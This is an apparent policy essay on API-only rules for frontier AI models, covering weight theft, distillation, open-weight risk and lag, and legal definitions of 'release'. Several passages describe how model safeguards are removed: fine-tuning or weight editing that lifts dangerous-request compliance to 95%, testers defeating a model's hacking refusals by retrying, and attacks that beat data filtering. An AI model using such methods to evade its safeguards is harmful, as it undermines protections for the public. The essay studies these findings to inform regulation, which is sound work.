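The distillation campaigns of 2026 are some evidence against widespread theft. If Anthropic's account is right, Chinese developers went to great trouble to copy Claude, which would have made little sense if they already had its weights. But a state intelligence agency might steal weights and not share them with its country's companies, so the campaigns are weaker evidence against theft by states.

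Developers could make stolen copies easier to trace by watermarking the weights. Brown and colleagues found this cheap and reasonably robust, and preferred it to the other defences they tested, such as making the weights harder to compress. The watermark does not stop a theft, and an investigator needs the suspect weights to check for it, so it is most useful if the thief publishes or sells the model. A regulator would depend largely on developers to detect and report thefts that stay private. Khanna asked the five companies for data on every known attempt to gain illegal access to their weights, and a law could require them to report such attempts routinely and confidentially.

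## What publishing the weights would add

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone obtain a copy, whereas stealing them adds one more holder. How much an API-only rule achieves by preventing publication depends on what people can already get without those weights.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of publishing a model is the risk that publication adds to what existing tools already pose. In an invented example, 20% of amateurs could complete a dangerous task with a search engine, 25% with a hosted model and its safeguards, and 30% with an open-weight model that is already public. If a newly published model raises the figure to 33%, publication adds three percentage points. Someone who compared the new model with having no tools would attribute all 33 percentage points to it.

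NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than each of three others: the risk from similar models with closed weights, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights that are already public. The last comparison matters because nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction works best on models more capable than those already public.

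*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst first describes the attacker and the method, then the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then asks what risk open models add, how easily society could defend against it, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against this procedure and found six incomplete. Those six studies had therefore not shown that open models increase the risk, though this did not prove that the risks were small.

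They also worked through two cases themselves. For fake sexual images, they found a considerable marginal risk, because people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. For finding software flaws, they judged the risk low, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. That February 2024 judgment assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. In 2026 some defenders had better tools because Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and publishing the weights would have removed that advantage.

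A regulator who looks only at the marginal risk of each release can miss how much risk accumulates. If ten successive models each add three points of risk, every release looks minor, but together they add thirty. NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another. A regulator could detect the cumulative increase by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed earlier date.

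NTIA concluded in 2024 that there was not enough evidence to say that restrictions on publishing model weights were warranted, or to rule them out for the future. It added that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had released a dangerous model.

### What a misuser gains

Because a published model runs without the provider's logs, filters and account rules, its main safeguard is the training that taught it to refuse.

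In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection that training gives. They studied ten models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights. They removed the safeguards in two known ways, fine-tuning and editing the weights directly, and tested the models before and after. One test counted how often a model answered dangerous questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Another used harmless multiple-choice questions to estimate the model's knowledge of related subjects.

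The original Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. Without safeguards, they answered up to 95%. Their knowledge scores hardly changed, ranging from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. The safety training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge.

The researchers multiplied each model's accuracy by its compliance rate to estimate what a misuser could get. For a model with 85% accuracy, the product is about 0.04 at 5% compliance and 0.81 at 95%. For a model with 55% accuracy, it is only 0.52 at 95% compliance. The gap between the safeguarded and stripped versions therefore grew with model size. A developer that tested only the safeguarded versions would see little difference between a small model and a large one.

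The product is a rough measure, since a model that picks the right multiple-choice answer may still give poor practical instructions. The study also covered only two model families, both with fairly basic safeguards. But newer open-weight models have not clearly done better. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that testers got past this by trying a few more times.

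### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text that could help with biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training.

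This is a large improvement over a poor starting point. By a rough calculation, processing 300 million tokens once with a model of that size would take about nine hours on a single H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed. No defence in the study withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with relevant information in the prompt. Filtering therefore helps most against people who lack the knowledge it removes and cannot easily find it.

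In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out the unwanted knowledge and also trained the model against it. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous material, and repeatedly adjusted the model during its initial training to make it worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, a model with one billion weights needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one protected only by filtering. The trade-off between this resistance and the model's other knowledge improved with size, but a model with one billion weights is still tiny compared with a frontier model.

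Developers of biological models already filter their training data. For Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes can improve some of its potentially dangerous abilities. It is unclear how the fine-tuned model's abilities compare with those it would have had without filtering.

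Filtering is harder to apply to hacking. A developer can remove papers about a class of viruses and still have a useful general assistant, but the skill of finding a flaw in a program is close to the skill of fixing it. Removing enough material to keep a model from finding flaws would probably make it a worse programmer.

### What researchers and other users gain

Published weights let outsiders study a model without the developer's permission. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined 66 safety papers and drew on interviews with 12 researchers to find out what researchers need. Twenty-two of the papers used only open models and six used only an API. Another 32 used models that the researchers or their organisations had built, an option few academics had. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how a model works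 internally, relied on an API alone.

An API could supply more than most do. The table follows Bucknall and Trager's five kinds of access.

| Access | What researchers do with it | How an API could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Test the model's answers to many prompts | Already standard, though token scores are often restricted |
| Fine-tuning | Study how training changes behaviour | A tuning service that explains its method |
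| Inspection | Examine the calculations behind an answer | Run the researcher's analysis on the provider's servers |
| Modification | Switch off part of the model and observe the effect | Allow approved changes on the provider's servers |
| Background | Compare versions or check the training data | Disclose documents and host related models |

Researchers do not always need to see the weights to learn from them. A provider could train a researcher's probe on the model's internal calculations and return only the result. Bucknall and Trager recommend a research API that gives trusted users such features, and stable model versions so that others can repeat an experiment.

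Such an API would reduce the drawbacks of withholding weights, but some of its features would weaken containment. Token scores, for example, make it easier to distil a model or recover its final layer. The provider would also decide who gets access, and might be reluctant to admit a researcher who wants to expose its mistakes. Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access already affected which projects they could pursue.

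Researchers can't solve every problem with the weights alone. Kapoor and colleagues note that tracing a model's bias to its source requires the training data, which developers of open-weight models often withhold.

Other users value open weights for privacy and control. A hospital can process patient records on its own machines, and a company can keep using a model after its developer retires it. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the July attack on its systems. Open weights also affect competition, and they let people change a model's rules on acceptable speech, which the provider of a hosted model sets for everyone.

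In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that withholding weights can backfire, especially in countries without the hardware to train their own models. People there may turn to unsupervised services or foreign providers, which leaves regulators with less information than before. Gomes relies partly on a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that people evade workplace bans, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if a developer withheld one frontier model while slightly weaker ones remained free to download.

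The benefits of publishing a model's weights also depend on what people can already download. If a hospital can already download a nearly equivalent model, publishing the newest one adds little to its privacy. But researchers can't use an older open-weight model to study abilities that exist only in the most advanced models. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees raised this problem.

### How far behind open-weight models are

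The open-weight lag is how long open-weight models take to match what the best hosted model could do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated it using a score that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the earlier leader's.

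The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on public ones, and that companies sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Interconnects cautions that CAISI's choice of tests strongly affected its result, and that both organisations tested coding with simpler software than programmers normally use.

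The general lag may not apply to particular dangers. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as a hosted model from four months earlier, and on the longer attacks it matched one from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills, so it is not clear that the gap is still shrinking.

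Kimi K3 was a test of these estimates. Moonshot first offered it as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights by 27 July 2026. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind, and at least four.

Kimi K3's cyber results were further from the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) judged K3 significantly below the latest leading models. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 in none.

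TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the two institutes nonetheless considered K3 able to attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show how often K3 would succeed against a real company.

The institutes had switched off the American models' external safeguards for these tests, so these models' scores indicate what publishing the weights would make available. An ordinary customer would get less from the hosted versions. For a forbidden task, an attacker may do better with a weaker open-weight model that complies than with a stronger hosted one that refuses. Containment can therefore keep the strongest capabilities from attackers, but they still have a fairly capable alternative.

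### How long containment lasts

A simple model combines the open-weight lag with the other ways a capability can escape. It counts the time from a model's hosted launch:

containment period = the shortest of the times until an open equivalent, a successful distillation or a theft

Suppose an open equivalent appears after a lag of four months and the weights have a 10% chance of being stolen each year, a figure chosen only for illustration. If that risk is constant, the chance of a theft within the four months is 1 − 0.9^(4/12), or about 3.5%. The table shows how this chance changes with the lag.

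| Time until an open equivalent | Chance that theft comes first | Average containment period |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.5% | 3.9 months |
| 7 months | 6% | 6.8 months |
| 1 year | 10% | 11.4 months |
| 2 years | 19% | 21.6 months |
| 5 years | 41% | 46.6 months |

With a four-month lag, theft shortens the average period by about two days. Even a 30% yearly chance of theft would mean an 11% chance within those four months. Better security therefore adds little time if an equivalent will soon be free to download, but it is essential if no other developer is likely to publish one for years.

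The table omits distillation because the measured lag already includes whatever help open-weight developers get from it, and a separate entry would count that help twice. Distillation needs its own figure when someone wants to copy only a narrow skill. If a company can train a student model to match the teacher at one kind of attack in two months, containment of that skill ends after two months, even if the student is much worse at everything else.

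The three events also differ in who gets the capability. An open equivalent makes it available to everyone. A secret theft may give it to one intelligence agency but not to ordinary criminals, and a company that distils a model may keep the resulting model to itself. A regulator could therefore leave secret thefts out of the calculation if it were worried mainly about criminals, but not if it were worried about a rival state.

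### Whether a short delay is worth having

A four-month delay can be valuable if people use it to prepare. AISI describes the cyber lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

Preparing during a delay can reduce risk much more than the delay alone. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a disaster each year once a capability is freely available. Over ten years, the total risk is about 18.3%. A four-month delay with no preparation reduces it to 17.7%. If defenders use those months to halve the yearly risk from then on, the ten-year total falls to about 9.3%. These numbers are invented, but the difference between them illustrates why a regulator should ask what defenders will do during the delay.

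Four months may be enough to repair important software, but not to develop a vaccine and distribute it worldwide. The delay may therefore help more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, unless it repeats with each new model and defenders keep using the extra time. If open-weight models consistently trail hosted ones, governments and researchers can also observe what a hosted model can do before similar open-weight models arrive.

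The benefits of preparation go first to organisations with access to the hosted model and enough staff to use it. A large software company can search its products for flaws, while a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers. A repair can also reveal the flaw it fixes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. The hospital gains from the delay only if its suppliers find the flaws and the repairs reach its computers before attackers can exploit the flaws.

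## Defining "release" in a rule against it

A law that forbids releasing a model's weights has to specify which acts count as a release. If it covers only posting the file online, a developer could give private copies to a thousand customers without breaking it. But a law that covers every way of making the model available would also forbid the API access it is supposed to allow. Legislators can borrow from several existing definitions, though most were written for other purposes.

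### Release and export in US law

The most detailed definitions are in the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending a controlled item out of the United States in any manner is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

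A release in this sense happens when a foreign person learns the technology or source code by inspecting something that reveals it or through a spoken or written exchange. If a Canadian engineer in Texas studies a controlled design on a colleague's screen, the colleague may have exported the design to Canada even though no file was transferred.

The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as opposed to the source code that programmers write and read. A company can therefore give a finished program to a foreign employee in the United States without making a deemed export, although sending it abroad would still be an export. Model weights resemble object code because people can run them but can hardly read them. But when the government put some weights on its control list in 2025, it classified them as technology, so the exclusion did not apply.

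These definitions suit an API-only rule badly. Export law does not restrict transfers between Americans inside the United States, so a developer could give its weights to every company in the country. But the law can restrict a foreign employee who works on the weights without copying them off the developer's servers.

### The exception for published material

The regulations do not control most unclassified technology and software that is already available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website is enough to make it available in this sense. A company may therefore need a licence to send an unpublished file to one foreign customer but not to publish it.

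The export-control exception for published material makes more sense for information than for dangerous tools. It protects the free exchange of knowledge, and there is little point in licensing exports of something that anyone can download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right points. An API-only rule has to apply before publication, because copying the exception would permit developers to publish weights, which the rule is meant to prevent.

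BIS has already narrowed the exception for two kinds of software. Published encryption software stays under control unless it meets further conditions. Files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame also stay under control. The gun files are more like weights, because anyone with the right machine can use them without understanding how they work. A law could likewise keep a covered model's weights under control after they are published.

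It should also settle what happens after a theft. The exception does not specify who must have made the material public, so someone could argue that the control no longer applies to stolen weights once the thief posts them.

### The short life of the control on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned advanced chips but also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of some advanced models. The rule did not restrict open-weight models. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) attributes this to the practical impossibility of containing published weights.

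The control extended to weights that companies produced abroad with certain American-controlled computing equipment. A note in the regulations clarified that this included weights that were later fine-tuned or quantized (stored with fewer digits per number to make the file smaller). Without the note, a company could have claimed that a slightly altered model was new and therefore uncontrolled.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The rule legally remained in place, although many accounts treat the announcement as the rescission. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to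 repeal it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office also concluded that a blanket decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally removed 4E091 only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

When Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the regulations still contained a control on model weights that the department had declined to enforce. Even if enforced, that control would have been an awkward basis for the order, because Anthropic's customers sent prompts and never received weights.

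### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Before the June order, no export control had applied to access to the two models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Reddie reports that Commerce's second letter, which relaxed the order, exempted "deemed exports and reexports" of Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees. This exemption makes sense only if giving someone access to a hosted model can be an export.

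Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control.

| What the government controls | Whom the control affects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive such answers | The government must connect the answers to a controlled item |
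| Any access to the model | Every foreign user | Export law has not traditionally covered remote use of software |

A control on the weights has the clearest legal basis, but Rozenshtein warns that it could keep foreign researchers from fixing the problems that worry the government. Over time, it would also make it harder for American companies to recruit those researchers.

The case for controlling answers depends on the definition of "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model explains how to build a controlled hacking tool, its answer might be technology, and the provider plainly gives that answer to the user. But this theory would cover only some answers, so to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that the provider's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. The exception for published material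 would also exclude answers that merely repeat public information, and Anthropic maintained that the flaws its model had found were already known.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the widest reading, that any access is an export, most closely and concludes that an answer to a prompt is probably not a release of the model. BIS explained in its 2016 revision of the definitions that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release either. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Fable's users send and receive text without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. If this is not a release, Commerce had no authority under the deemed-export rule to cut off foreign nationals in the United States. For users abroad, the government could instead argue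 that the provider was transmitting something out of the country, but only the answer crosses the border.

According to the essay, the government will probably reply that customers can distil a model from its answers, so access amounts to a release. The essay answers that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, though with difficulty, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If that possibility does not make handing over object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make answering a prompt a release.

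This reply is persuasive for users inside the United States but weaker for those abroad, because the exclusion of object code applies only to deemed exports. The distillation argument is also too broad. Under it, a single contract summary would count as an export just as a campaign that collects millions of answers would, even though a student model learns almost nothing from one summary. A government worried about distillation could prohibit the covert collection of answers for training without calling every answer an export.

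The government's theory might help a company escape the controls. If answering prompts releases a model, a service open to almost any paying customer begins to resemble publication, which would take the model outside the regulations. According to the essay, the exception for published material gives Anthropic a plausible defence. The defence looks weak on the ordinary meaning of the words, since Anthropic had kept the weights secret, but it becomes stronger if the government insists that customers were receiving the model itself.

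The order had other legal problems. One of the provisions Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a limited group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to every foreign national. The Treasury's sanctions power, which already covers some cloud services for Russia, would have been an even weaker basis, according to the essay, partly because Congress has barred the use of that power against "informational materials".

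A court could have settled some of these questions. Legion, a legal technology company, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its Canadian developers had lost access to the model at the centre of their work, a harm the company called "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the export statute, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate harm, and no court appears to have ruled on whether access is an export.

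### Remote access as a separate category

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would regulate remote use directly by adding "remote access" to the activities that export law can control, alongside exports and transfers within a foreign country. It would cover a foreign person who uses an item under US jurisdiction over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The government could then regulate remote use of a model that met these conditions without having to argue that answering a prompt releases the model.

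The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate, where it went to a committee. It had not become law by mid-November. The House vote is some evidence that current law does not cover remote use, but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about what the law already covers.

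WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. But in November 2026 BIS issued its rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres without waiting for the Senate. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to the regulations, because the provider was not sending the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the new rule.

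The November rule is about chips, but it may also affect hosted models. WilmerHale reads it as covering a data centre that rents computing power to a permitted customer, if that customer then trains or provides AI models for a Chinese company.

BIS also claims that part of this restriction has existed since 2023, when it banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. Many companies had assumed this phrase covered buying chips but not renting time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the bureau for discovering a prohibition that nobody else had noticed. An API-only law could avoid a similar dispute by stating that answering a request is not a release. Any limits on who may send requests could then go in a separate provision.

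### Deployment in European and state laws

Laws written for AI tend to use wider terms than "release". The European Union's AI Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, which means supplying them there for the first time in the course of business, whether paid or free. A company can do this through an API or a download. The term suits duties that every provider should have, such as documenting a model, but a ban on placing a model on the market would forbid hosting it as well as publishing it.

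The Act also excuses open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights and uses a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. An open-weight model with a restrictive licence does not qualify, although people can copy it just as easily. An API-only rule should therefore not depend on the licence.

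California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. An API-only rule has to treat the listed acts differently. API customers use a model, and fine-tuning customers may modify it, but neither can copy it. A ban on release could therefore define release as making a model available for copying, and leave out the other three acts.

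New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, went further and also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment. Lawmakers later agreed to amendments that brought the act closer to California's. The original wording has some appeal after the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a model that OpenAI was using only internally, but it would not help define release because the weights stay with the developer during internal use.

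### A draft definition

A definition of "release" for an API-only rule has to specify what the recipient gets, who the recipient is, who controls the copy, and what the person responsible knew or intended.

> A person releases a covered model by purposely, knowingly or recklessly giving anyone its weights, or the means to obtain them, outside the developer's control. Weights are outside the developer's control if the recipient can copy them, or can keep running them after the developer withdraws permission. A host approved by the regulator is within the developer's control while it runs the model only on the developer's instructions. "Weights" includes any version made from the original weights that keeps, or could cheaply regain, the abilities for which the law covers the model. It also includes any part that would give the recipient such a version when combined with material the recipient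 can already obtain. Answering requests from servers under the developer's control is not a release.

The definition applies to any person because a cloud company or a customer can also pass weights on. It does not mention nationality, since an American can leak a file as easily as a foreigner. It requires at least recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The Remote Access Security Act would also cover negligence, but a separate duty to secure the weights is a better way to deal with carelessness.

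The table compares this draft with two simpler wordings. The narrow one forbids "publishing the model's weights online". The broad one forbids "allowing the weights, or anything derived from them, to reach anyone outside the company". Read literally, the broad wording even covers the model's answers, because they are calculated from the weights.

| Case | How the narrow wording errs | How the broad wording errs | Result under the draft |
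|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud partner's servers | Lets the host use the weights as it likes | Forbids ordinary hosting | Not a release if the host is approved and follows instructions |
| Customer's own data centre | Permits an unrestricted copy | Forbids even a sealed machine that the developer can switch off | Depends on whether the customer can copy the weights or keep running them |
| Encrypted weights on a device | Permits them even if users can extract the key | Forbids storing an encrypted backup with another company | A release if the user can obtain usable weights |
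| Gated download | Permits any number of private copies | Forbids copies for government testers | A release, unless the law exempts the recipient |
| Foreign employees | Lets any employee pass on a private copy | Excludes outside contractors, and foreign staff too if it follows export law | Not a release while they work on the developer's systems |
| Leak | Misses a private leak | Can make the victim of a theft liable | A release by whoever leaks the weights |
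| Add-on from fine-tuning | Permits an add-on that makes a public model dangerous | Forbids giving customers their own add-ons | Depends on whether the recipient can obtain the rest of the model |
| Distilled student | Makes no error, if the law tests the student separately | Covers models trained on the teacher's answers | Not a release of the teacher |
| Compressed version | Permits it if "weights" means the exact original numbers | Forbids even a version too damaged to be dangerous | A release if the dangerous abilities remain or are cheap to restore |

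### Copies on other people's machines

As the hosting cases show, a definition cannot rely on contracts alone. A cloud company promises not to copy the weights or use them for itself, but so does a researcher who accepts the licence for a gated download. A regulator can inspect a few large hosts, require them to limit their employees' access, and punish them for violations, but it could not do this for thousands of researchers. The draft therefore relies on the regulator's approval for cloud hosts and, in every other case, on what the recipient is able to do.

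A bank that wants a model in its own data centre is a harder case. Suppose the developer installs a locked machine that works only if it receives a new authorisation every 24 hours. The developer can end the bank's access within a day by withholding authorisation, which satisfies that part of the test. But the developer would also have to show that the bank's engineers, who can open the machine at any time, could not copy the weights. If they could, the installation would be a release, however strict the contract.

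Encryption raises a similar question. BIS does not treat sending or storing unclassified technology as an export if strong encryption protects it all the way to the intended recipient, nobody else has the key, and the sender does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. This rule is sensible for a backup that no one can read, but a phone that runs a model has to decrypt the weights to use them. The key must therefore be somewhere on the phone, where a skilled user may find it.

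A law should also cover decryption keys, since one person could publish an encrypted file and another could publish the key. US export law already requires permission to transfer a key if the sender knows that this would release controlled technology or software without authorisation. BIS has clarified that, for this purpose, releasing software includes releasing object code (Federal Register, 2023). The draft covers keys by including "the means to obtain" the weights.

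The encryption rules also contain a template for gated downloads. Making controlled encryption software available online counts as an export unless the provider takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers. For certain products, these include checking the addresses of computers that request the software and making recipients confirm that they are not acting for a government. Such precautions might keep a foreign ministry from downloading the file directly, but they do not stop an approved recipient from passing it on. For a dangerous AI model, exempting a short list of recipients, such as a government testing institute, would be safer than exempting any developer that takes a listed set of precautions.

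### Employees and leaks

A definition based on control treats foreign employees like any others. Letting an engineer from India work on the weights through the developer's systems is not a release. Taking a copy home to share is a release, even if the employee is American. A government might still want to keep certain people away from the weights to prevent espionage, but it can do that through security rules without changing the meaning of "release".

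Leaks are the main reason to include intent in the definition. Meta gave its 2023 language model to approved researchers before someone posted it publicly. Under the draft, a company that sent researchers copies of a covered model that they could pass on would have released it as soon as it did so, and whoever later posted the weights would have made a further release. A company whose weights were stolen from its secure servers would not have released them.

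If the law treated every theft of model weights as a release by the developer, a company that reported a theft would be confessing to an offence. That would discourage the reports regulators depend on. Separate penalties for poor security and for failing to report a theft would give the company a reason to protect its weights without giving it a reason to hide their loss. But if a company knew that anyone could download its weights and chose to leave them accessible, a court could find that it had recklessly released them.

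### Altered and distilled versions

Compression shows why a law cannot identify a model by its exact numbers. The heavily compressed model in Brown and colleagues' experiment kept nearly all its accuracy, although its file no longer contained the original numbers. A developer could have published that version under a rule that covered only the original numbers. But a rule that covered every altered version forever would also forbid publishing a small model that had lost all the dangerous abilities.

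The phrase "could cheaply regain" covers versions that are only temporarily damaged. A regulator could set the limit at a share of the original training cost, perhaps 1%. The brief retraining that repaired the compressed model would cost far less than that. The developer should have to prove that an ability is gone, because it has the original model for comparison and can test how much retraining would bring the ability back.

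A rule that covers fine-tuning add-ons has to account for what the recipient already has. A customer who downloads an add-on for a secret model cannot run it without the rest of the weights, so the download releases very little. But suppose a developer publishes a model that is too weak for the law to cover, and a year later publishes a small add-on that makes it much better at attacking computer networks. Anyone could then combine the two files into a model that might be covered, even though neither file would be a covered model alone. The draft treats the add-on as a release if the combined model is a version of one that the law covers.

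A distilled student is different because its developer needs only the teacher's answers, not the teacher's weights. If the law treated every student as a copy of its teacher, it might cover any model whose training data included web pages written by Claude, and investigators would struggle to prove where the text came from. A simpler rule would treat the student as a new model and forbid its release if tests show it has the same dangerous abilities. The rule would have to cover models based on what they can do. If it covered only models that took a great deal of computing power to train, it could miss a student that learned a dangerous skill from a few thousand answers.

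## What a regulator gains by forbidding release

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator can still fine the developer, but it has no practical way to change how the model behaves on other people's machines. If the law forbids release, the regulator keeps the power to give orders to an identifiable party, demand logs, require better safeguards after approving a model, and reconsider the approval. Each of these powers depends on preparations that the ban alone does not require.

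### A party that can carry out an order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ended public access to Fable 5 by sending a single letter to one company. Sometimes a request is enough. Mayer Brown notes that later that month another developer initially limited its newest models to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to.

An order works only if the regulator can enforce it and the provider can carry it out. A company that hosts its model abroad may ignore the regulator. Anthropic was willing to comply but could not tell foreign users from Americans.

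The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require companies to be able to stop their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If officials applied the revenue test to each new model separately, the bill would not cover a model in its first week. Fable 5, for example, would not have been covered in its first week.

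The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others, so it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that break-in. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover internal use. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

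### Logs that still exist

A regulator can use a provider's logs to find out what a customer did with a model, but only if the provider has kept them. Suppose a provider keeps logs for 30 days, as Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 allowed. It discovers a harmful request after 20 days and takes another 15 days to report it, the limit in the AI Kill Switch Act. The regulator hears about the request on day 35, when the log may already have been deleted. A law should therefore require providers to preserve the relevant logs as soon as they suspect an incident.

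A regulator that could read any log at will would have access to millions of private conversations. For routine supervision, it could instead ask for summary figures, such as the number of severe alerts and how quickly staff dealt with them. The law could require a court order before officials read a particular person's conversations.

### Changing safeguards after approval

A regulator can approve a hosted model before its safeguards are perfect because the provider can improve them later. The regulator needs legal power to require those improvements, and someone has to keep testing whether the safeguards work.

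The provider can also weaken its safeguards after approval. It has a commercial reason to do so, since strict filters annoy customers. Outsiders may not notice. But if every change needed permission, urgent repairs would have to wait. A licence could let the provider tighten its safeguards at once and report the change afterwards, but require notice and new tests before it loosens them.

### Reconsidering the approval

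Keeping a model hosted lets a regulator postpone the decision about publishing it. The delay is worthwhile only if the regulator is likely to learn something. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous if published. Publishing it brings 20 units of benefit if it is safe and does 100 units of harm if it is dangerous. Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 8 units on average.

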